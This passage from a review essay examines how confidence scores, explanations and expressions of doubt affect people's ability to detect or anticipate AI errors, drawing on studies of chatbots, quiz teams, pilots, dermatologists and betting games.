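| PaLM2, multiple choice | 50% | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, short answers | 63% | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' scores separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but people who read the explanations did little better than chance. On the multiple-choice questions, people also overestimated the models' accuracy, and by more than the models' own scores did.

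In a second experiment with 179 other people, the researchers instructed the models to write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and varied the length of the explanation. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. A third version gave only the answer and the stated confidence, in about nine words. People thought an answer more likely to be right when the explanation was longer, but longer explanations did not make them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their average AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the nine-word version, and the data favoured no difference by about four to one.

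People's estimates also rose as the wording changed from "not sure" to "somewhat sure" to "sure" with all three models. But telling a model to express doubt could change its reasoning as well as its tone. On a physics question about two carts that collide and stick together, GPT-3.5 correctly answered that they have the same velocity. When the researchers told it to sound unsure, it added that the carts might not be moving in the same direction, which is impossible once they are stuck together.

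Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence. They set two thresholds on the confidence score and kept only people's estimates from cases where a low score happened to come with "not sure", a middling one with "somewhat sure" and a high one with "sure". For all three models, these estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones than estimates made with the usual explanations.

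No participant used an assistant with matched wording. The researchers balanced the wording across questions, so "not sure" appeared on both strong and weak answers and did not help participants tell them apart. People followed the wording anyway, as they followed the scripted labels that Fregosi and colleagues tested. They might follow consistently informative wording more closely.

Matched wording did not improve people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions. They gave the same answer as the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. As with the income predictions, warnings helped little because people had no better answer to give.

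All these estimates were about an answer on the screen, so they measure detection. At the end of the session, the researchers asked participants to predict their own accuracy on similar questions from each topic. Asking them to predict the model's accuracy too would have been a simple test of anticipation, because it would have shown whether they had noticed which topics the model was weak on.

### Expressions of doubt

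Chatbots express doubt in many more ways than the three in that experiment. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often people relied on an answer after different opening phrases. The table includes some of these phrases.

| Opening phrase | People relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| I'm not completely sure, maybe it's | 0% |
| I'm not sure, maybe it's | 4% |
| I'm pretty sure it's | 52% |
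| I'm fairly sure it's | 68% |
| I would answer it's | 68% |
| I'm pretty confident it's | 84% |
| I am certain it's | 96% |

All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase, so the difference between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" could easily be chance. The gap between doubtful and confident phrases is far too large to be chance, though most of the doubtful phrases also contained "maybe", which may account for some of the effect. "I would answer it's" expresses no particular confidence, yet people relied on it as often as on "fairly sure". This fits Marcoccia and colleagues' finding that people tend to accept an answer that comes without a warning.

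Kim and colleagues (2024) tested first-person expressions of doubt in answers to medical questions in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*. According to the summary in *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), these phrases changed how much people relied on the answers and how much they trusted the system, but the effect depended heavily on the exact wording. Designers therefore cannot assume that a phrase that worked in one experiment will work equally well when reworded.

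Later researchers have marked doubtful passages within an answer instead of adding a phrase at the start. Warren and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Bo, Wan and Anderson in which highlighting the uncertain parts reduced overreliance but also led people to reject more correct answers. Any warning is likely to have this second effect if people take it to mean that the answer is wrong. If an answer that begins "I'm not sure" has a 40% chance of being right, a user with no better source loses useful information by ignoring it.

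Expressing doubt about one answer also does little to help the user with the next question. If the chatbot says "I'm not sure" in its answer about the burst pipe, the clerk has a reason to check that answer, but "I often misread exclusions" would also warn her about later questions. Each phrase in *Relying on the Unreliable* concerns a single answer, and a user's questions may vary too much for her to see a pattern in the doubtful answers.

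### Explanations compared with stated probabilities

Reasons and numbers give users different ways to catch an error, and which works better may depend on the task. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on visual puzzles and on verbal logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. Each participant saw ten items with the AI's answer, which was right on six and wrong on four. The researchers selected items to produce this split and did not alter the AI's answers. They use "recovery" to mean rejecting a wrong answer from the AI and finding the right one.

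| Task | Shown with the AI's answer | Agreement when AI was right | Recovery when AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles | Language model's explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Visual puzzles | Probability of each option | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Logic questions | Nothing more | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Logic questions | Language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
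| Logic questions | Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Logic questions | Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

On the visual puzzles, people recovered from more than twice as many errors with probabilities as with explanations. But each condition had only 20 people, and neither recovery (p = .055) nor accuracy differed significantly across the four kinds of AI support.

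The puzzle comparison also involved two different AIs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, produced the explanations and the answers they supported, while DCNet, an image network trained on puzzles of this type, produced the probabilities. The researchers selected ten puzzles separately for each condition, so the errors may have been harder to catch in one condition than in another. The result is therefore weak evidence that probabilities work better than explanations, and it doesn't show whether probabilities from a language model would help.

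The logic questions do provide such evidence, because one model, ChatGPT-5, supplied the answers, the explanations and the probabilities. People given its explanations were significantly more accurate than those in every other condition, and were the only group to beat the AI's own accuracy of 60%. Their lead in recovery is less certain, because Cohen and colleagues report the same test statistic for recovery as for accuracy, and one of the two is probably a copying error.

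ChatGPT-5 often gave its chosen answer a very high probability even when that answer was wrong, which may be why the probabilities failed on the logic questions. An explanation can reveal such an error to someone who can follow the argument, whatever the stated confidence. The participants were university students with backgrounds in science and engineering, so they may have been better than most chatbot users at spotting errors this way.

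The puzzles show the opposite problem, in which people had useful numbers but did not fully use them. Cohen and colleagues calculated how people would have scored under a simple rule that accepted DCNet's answer if its top probability was more than 10 percentage points above the next, and otherwise kept the person's answer. The rule would have got 69.5% of the puzzles right, while the same 20 people got 60.5% right.

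In an earlier study in the same paper, explanations made people more confident in their answers but not more accurate, which helps to explain why reasons can be risky. The 27 students saw the AI's answer to each puzzle and then an explanation, either written text or a heat map. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after the answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, hardly changed after the answer but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 after the explanation.

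In all three studies, participants could see the AI's answer when they made their final choice, so better recovery on the logic questions could mean that people judged each argument on its merits without learning anything about which kinds of argument ChatGPT-5 gets wrong.

### What chatbot users ask for

Warren and colleagues interviewed eight chatbot users aged 16 to 29 about the signals they would like to see. All of them wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, and most preferred a percentage to a label such as "high confidence". They also wanted to know how the chatbot had arrived at the figure. They asked for sources, ideally with the relevant passage quoted, but admitted that they would not always check them.

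The interviewees disagreed about what a percentage meant. Some took it as the probability that the answer was correct, some as the share of the answer that was accurate, and some as the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the chatbot had already verified the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several switched between meanings during the interview. None of the meanings Warren and colleagues report refers to how often the chatbot is right on similar questions.

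In a survey of 1,000 American chatbot users, 79% thought it important to know when a chatbot was not confident about health or medical advice, and 77% thought so for legal matters. Yet asking the chatbot for its confidence was among the least common ways of checking an answer. People more often searched online or looked at the sources.

The researchers then showed each of 5,151 people a screenshot of one chatbot exchange about gardening, physics or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some people saw a right answer and others a wrong one. The answer came with a confidence label, a more prominent confidence bubble, a percentage, a list of sources, sources with a sentence expressing confidence or doubt, or nothing extra. Any confidence signal was high for some people and low for others, regardless of whether the answer was right.

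On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the accuracy of answers with a high-confidence signal at 3.77 and those with a low-confidence signal at 3.62. Ratings differed by about the same amount between right and wrong answers. Percentages, which most interviewees had preferred, received the lowest initial trust ratings. They could still be a good signal, since less trust is appropriate when an answer is wrong.

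Once the researchers revealed whether the answer was right, the type of signal stopped affecting trust. Among people who had seen a confidence signal, trust rose by 0.45 points if the answer was right and fell by 1.42 if it was wrong. Trust fell more when the wrong answer had come with high confidence. A confident error may therefore damage trust in a chatbot as a whole, but the experiment does not show whether people would have trusted it less only on similar questions or on all questions.

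The study measured what people wanted and how they rated an answer, but not whether a confidence signal changed their behaviour. Nobody had to act on the answer, which the researchers name as a limitation. Each participant also had only one exchange and could not learn a pattern of errors, so the study could not test whether the signals helped them anticipate failures.

### Choosing before the answer appears

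The quiz tournaments in *AI, Take the Wheel* come closer to testing anticipation, because players made some choices before seeing the AI's answer. The tournaments involved 23 experienced quiz players in nine teams, along with 16 AI agents built on language models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each game began with a question that any player or AI could answer by buzzing in. A wrong answer could cost points and shut the whole team out of the question. Between questions, a team could mute an AI, which stopped it from buzzing for the rest of the game.

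To mute an AI sensibly, a team had to predict how well it would answer upcoming questions. The AI's recent accuracy was the strongest predictor of whether a team muted it. Teams also muted up to 30% more on topics where the AIs were weak, such as music and spatial reasoning, and tended to let them play on literature and military history. Each game had a theme, so players had a clear reference class for the questions, which most chatbot users lack.

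Eight of the nine teams scored more by muting the AIs than the researchers estimate they would have by leaving them on. Those eight captured 79% of the gain available to a team with perfect foresight. Their timing was less good. Of all the decisions to mute, 73% came too late and 18% came too early, by an average of 9.8 questions. The paper also reports that teams muted 3.4 questions too early on average, which is impossible if the other figures are right, so the timing results should be treated with some caution.

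The study does not show that confidence scores helped teams make these predictions. Players saw the scores mainly in a second type of question, where the team gave its own answer and then saw the answers, scores and explanations of two AIs. What players learned there could have influenced their later decisions to mute an AI, but the researchers did not vary whether teams saw scores. In one game, an AI buzzed in with "Willy Wonka" at 90% confidence when the answer was Christ, and the team immediately asked to mute it. That team seems to have treated a single confident error as evidence about all the remaining questions.

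On the second type of question, players chose after seeing the AIs' answers, so their choices measure detection. They seldom cited the confidence scores when they revised an answer, and decisions based on the scores were right only 52.3% of the time. Different people had built the agents, so a score of 93% might not have meant the same thing for each agent. When the two AIs disagreed, the rate at which teams picked the right one rose from 27.1% to 75.0% over the tournament. They may have learned which agents to believe, or become better at judging the answers themselves.

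The quiz players soon found out whether an AI had been right. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested what happens without this feedback. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions, mostly on physics and probability. They then discussed five of them with a language model that argued for one option. On the first four, the model was always right for some people and always wrong for others. The researchers used the fifth to measure how the model's record affected how much people relied on it.

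With feedback after each question, people relied on the helpful model 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without feedback, they were persuaded 48% of the time by the model that had always been wrong and 38% of the time by the one that had always been right. This shows that without feedback, people did not carry a judgement of the model's reliability over to a new question. It is not a pure test of anticipation, because people read the model's argument before making their final choice.

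The errors in this experiment followed about as simple a pattern as possible, since the unhelpful model had been wrong every time. A clerk who wants to know whether her chatbot misreads exclusions has to find a much less obvious pattern, often without being told which of its answers were wrong.

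## Evidence from trained professionals and from repeated use

Jones and colleagues found that people who never learn whether a model was right cannot judge how far to rely on it. Pilots get this feedback from the aircraft. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) studied 30 instructor pilots who used a neural network to help them detect and handle ice, which can make an aircraft stall. Each pilot flew 28 approaches in a motion simulator. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half saw continual updates on its confidence.

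The pilots who saw updated confidence had significantly fewer stalls than those who were told only the aid's overall reliability, 70%. They were also more likely to reverse their first response to the ice when it wasn't working. *Preventing Misuse and Disuse of Automated Systems* (Price, 2012), a dissertation that reviews the experiment, adds that the pilots without updates made twice as many errors and followed the aid more often when they shouldn't have, especially under a heavy workload.

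This early experiment compared a changing confidence signal with a single figure for overall reliability. No group knew how reliable the aid was in particular kinds of icing, so the experiment can't show whether a reliability estimate for each kind would have worked as well as the changing signal.

The pilots with the updated display also estimated the aid's accuracy better, even though the experimenters had told the others how reliable it was. People may therefore form a more general belief about an aid from a series of confidence scores. But someone can know how often an aid is right without knowing where it fails. According to Price, the display also showed the aid's confidence on the previous four approaches, so the pilots may have judged its overall reliability from the screen. They would have had to fly further approaches without the display to show that they had learned when the aid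 fails.

The pilots also had to watch a panel for an equipment failure, which happened once per session, and everyone in both groups missed it. McGuirl and Sarter took this as a sign that the confidence display did not place an extra burden on attention. Price objects that this task could not reveal a difference between the groups because everyone failed it.

Price's own experiment found no benefit from confidence displays. Participants chose a Medicare prescription drug plan using software that recommended one, and some saw how confident the software was. None of the displays changed how much people trusted the recommendation, as measured by either ratings or behaviour. One possible reason is that people comparing plans already have many prices and conditions to keep in mind, which leaves little attention for another number. Price also points out that workplace operators can learn about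 a system through long practice, while a consumer may use one only once.

### Probabilities and similar images in skin diagnosis

Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020), in *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, tested several displays on 302 people from 41 countries, most of them dermatologists or doctors training in dermatology. Participants chose among seven diagnoses for images of pigmented skin lesions, first alone and then with help from a display. One display showed a neural network's probability for each diagnosis, and another showed its probability that the lesion was malignant. A third used the same network to find similar images with known diagnoses. A fourth showed how often earlier human raters had chosen each diagnosis.

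Accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0% when participants saw the network's seven probabilities. The network alone was 80.3% accurate on the full test set, though the mix of images may have been different. The probability of malignancy did not improve accuracy, which is understandable because it does not distinguish one benign diagnosis from another. The similar images did not help either. Participants spent an average of 16.5 seconds per case with them, compared with 4.6 seconds with the seven probabilities, and enlarged fewer of them over time.

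Similar images with known diagnoses show what similar lesions turned out to be, not how often the network was right about them, so this finding is not evidence against class reliability estimates. Suppose the network calls a lesion a mole and retrieves ten similar images, of which eight are moles and two are melanomas. The doctor would see the same ten images whether the network had called them all moles (80% accuracy), diagnosed them all correctly (100%), or mistaken both melanomas for moles and four of the moles for melanomas (40%).

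To turn this display into a class reliability estimate, a designer would have to add the network's own answer to each image and use images the network had not trained on. Gurney and colleagues recommend giving physicians this kind of information, but none of Tschandl and colleagues' displays included it.

How much people gained from the seven probabilities varied with their expertise. The least experienced participants changed 26.0% of their first diagnoses, compared with 14.7% for experts. The researchers inferred people's confidence from how long they took to answer. Experts who seemed unsure gained about 13 percentage points in accuracy, while those who seemed confident gained nothing. These estimates are rough because only 15 participants had more than ten years' experience.

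Participants at every level of experience were vulnerable to misleading probabilities. In another part of the study, whenever the network gave the right diagnosis the highest probability, Tschandl and colleagues switched the probabilities so that a random wrong diagnosis ranked first. Among 155 participants, a median gain of 9.5 percentage points became a median loss of 6.3 points. The lay people in Fregosi and colleagues' study similarly followed misleading confidence labels.

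All these results come from decisions made with the help on the screen, so they measure detection. But the researchers also taught one lesson about a whole class of cases. People often failed to recognise pigmented actinic keratoses, patches of sun-damaged skin that can become cancerous. The network did better, and an analysis of its attention showed that it made more use of the skin around the lesion. When the researchers taught medical students to look for sun damage there, correct diagnoses of these lesions rose from 32.5% to 47.3%. This lesson was about the disease, not the network's failures, but a short lesson about where the network fails could take the same form.

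### From stored images to the clinic

Doctors who judge stored images have the relevant training, but they have no patient in front of them and a wrong answer harms nobody. Tschandl and colleagues came closer to real decisions by asking dermatologists to reconsider suspicious lesions they had previously seen in person. The dermatologists saw the network's probabilities but did not know the patients had been their own. They switched from removing the lesion to monitoring it in 7 of 45 decisions about benign lesions. Correct specific diagnoses rose from 55.6% to 75.0%, but only 11 dermatologists took part.

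The same study also shows why reliability on test images may not carry over to a clinic. The network made the correct specific diagnosis in 53.9% of cases when given photographs that patients had taken of their own skin, compared with 76.2% on the comparison images. Doctors can easily recognise a patient's own photograph, so they could use this class reliability estimate before seeing the network's answer. They can't tell from it why the network does worse, because the photographs included both low-quality pictures and kinds of lesion missing from its training data.

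Later research has continued to use stored images. *Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis* (2024), a systematic review and meta-analysis, describes studies in which clinicians saw a probability, the three most likely diagnoses or similar images, all of which concern the lesion in view. In *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* (2025), 41 users of an online training platform judged images in batches of ten. Four of the ten lesions in each batch were malignant or early malignant, including two melanomas.

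That mix could mislead doctors about how far to trust a system's warnings in a clinic. Suppose a system flags 90% of malignant lesions and 20% of benign ones. When 40% of lesions are malignant, 75% of its warnings are correct. In a clinic where 5% are malignant, only about 19% are correct. A doctor who had learned from the batches would trust the warnings too much in the clinic, even though the system's accuracy on each kind of lesion had not changed.

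These studies of pilots and doctors contain almost no evidence about deployed systems. Simulators and stored images let researchers control what people see, but they cannot show what someone learns from using a confidence display at work for months. A hospital could test this by asking its doctors to predict, before they open any new results, which of the next week's cases the system will get wrong. It would also need a comparison group of doctors who used the same system without confidence scores.

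### After a run of confident errors

In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) studied how people's reliance on an AI changes over a series of answers. Online participants saw 60 questions, each with a simulated AI's answer and its confidence. For each question, they decided whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on that decision, and then learned whether the AI was right. The questions were about invented facts, so participants could not look up the answers and had to judge mainly by the AI's confidence.

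The AI was right 70% of the time on ordinary questions. Its confidence was between 45% and 85% when it was right and between 20% and 55% when it was wrong. Dhuliawala and colleagues call these answers calibrated, but every answer with a score between 55% and 85% was right, so the AI was underconfident in that range. The way the scores were generated implies an expected calibration error of about 0.27. However, the scores separated right answers from wrong ones very well, with an AUROC of about 0.96. A player who accepted every answer with a score of at least 45% and rejected the rest would have judged 91% of the answers correctly. Players who saw only ordinary questions judged 89% correctly.

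Other players saw ten ordinary questions, then five wrong answers with confidence between 70% and 100%, then 45 more ordinary questions. Until the wrong answers began, every answer with confidence above 55% had been right. The researchers also tried runs of one, three, seven and nine confident errors, with 27 to 39 players for each length.

| Confident errors | Average bet to question 40 | Average bet after question 40 | Correct judgements to question 40 | Correct judgements after question 40 | Earnings per question |
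|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | 92% | 92% | 5.3¢ |
| 1 | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ | 87% | 88% | 4.8¢ |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 5.9¢ | 84% | 82% | 5.0¢ |
| 5 | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 86% | 90% | 4.0¢ |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 5.5¢ | 80% | 86% | 3.7¢ |
| 9 | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ | 72% | 84% | 2.9¢ |

After five confident errors, players' judgement had almost recovered by the last 20 questions, but their bets had not. A comparison of each player's bets before and after the errors found a drop of 1.4 cents. The 45 questions that remained were therefore too few for bets to recover. But the whole game lasted only 6.7 minutes on average, so the experiment cannot show whether people would have recovered by the next day.

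The low bets cost players money. If a player is right with probability *p* and bets *b* cents, the average gain is *b*(2*p* − 1). At 90% accuracy, each extra cent bet earns 0.8 cents on average, so a player who cared only about average gain would always bet the full 10 cents.

Dhuliawala and colleagues use bet size as a measure of trust in the AI, but players were betting on their own judgement of whether its answer was right. A player who was sure that a low score meant a wrong answer could bet 10 cents against the AI. The bets therefore show how far players trusted the confidence score, which is not quite the same as their willingness to follow the AI.

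Another group saw five right answers with confidence between 10% and 40%. These players lowered their bets much less than players who saw five confident errors, but they earned almost as little per question (4.2 cents versus 4.0 cents). Players who saw neither earned 5.2 cents.

These changes in behaviour barely changed the expected calibration error. The paper reports values of 0.28% to 0.30% for all conditions, which must mean 0.28 to 0.30 given how it calculates the error. Five unusual answers among 60 have little effect on an average, and the measure also ignores the order of the answers.

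The researchers then trained models to predict each bet. A model given only the AI's current confidence was off by 2.9 cents on average, and a similar model also given the player's history was off by 2.0 cents. People can therefore respond differently to the same score. But the most useful part of the history was the player's average previous bet, so part of the improvement may come from some people always betting less than others.

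The players in *AI, Take the Wheel* had longer to learn about particular systems. Before each round of the quiz tournaments, teams chose two AI agents from a pool. They knew the agents only by nicknames, so they had to use earlier games to predict how well each would do. On the questions where teams saw the AIs' answers before deciding, errors fell from 28% to 18% over the rounds. This could reflect better use of the AIs, but the question themes also changed from game to game.

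Even with experience, teams failed to adopt a correct suggestion 64.5% of the time when one AI agreed with their wrong answer. Stronger teams were especially prone to this.

### Whether distrust stays with one kind of question

In a further experiment, Dhuliawala and colleagues mixed trivia and mathematics questions and told players which kind each one was. The AI made the run of confident errors only on trivia for 31 players, and only on mathematics for another 31. It then went back to its ordinary behaviour on both.

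Bets fell by 0.94 cents on the kind of question that had produced the errors and by 0.53 cents on the other kind. Both drops were significant, as was the difference between the average bets, which were 5.0 cents on the first kind and 5.4 cents on the second. Players therefore connected the errors with the kind of question, but their bets fell more than half as much on questions where the AI had given no unusual answers.

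This result matters here because users who want to predict failures must judge which other questions the AI will also get wrong. When distrust spreads to questions the AI still handles well, users form what Bansal and colleagues call an over-generalised mental model. The spread also fits Kelly and colleagues' finding that people expect an AI's abilities on different topics to be more alike than they are.

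It was reasonable for players to carry some caution over to the unaffected questions, because they could not know that the fault was limited to one kind. An AI that has just been confidently wrong about trivia may well have a fault that affects mathematics too. Players had less reason for caution as they saw more good answers to the unaffected questions, but Dhuliawala and colleagues do not report separately whether bets on those questions recovered.

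The experiment also made the pattern unusually easy to find, because it used only two kinds of question and labeled each kind. The researchers acknowledge that real inputs may not divide so clearly.

Players saw the AI's answer and confidence before every bet, so even the difference between the two kinds of question is only indirect evidence that they anticipated errors. They may have learned to distrust high confidence scores on trivia without expecting more wrong answers to trivia questions. The game could separate these possibilities if, after the run of errors, players saw only the label "trivia" or "mathematics" before betting on whether the AI would answer correctly.
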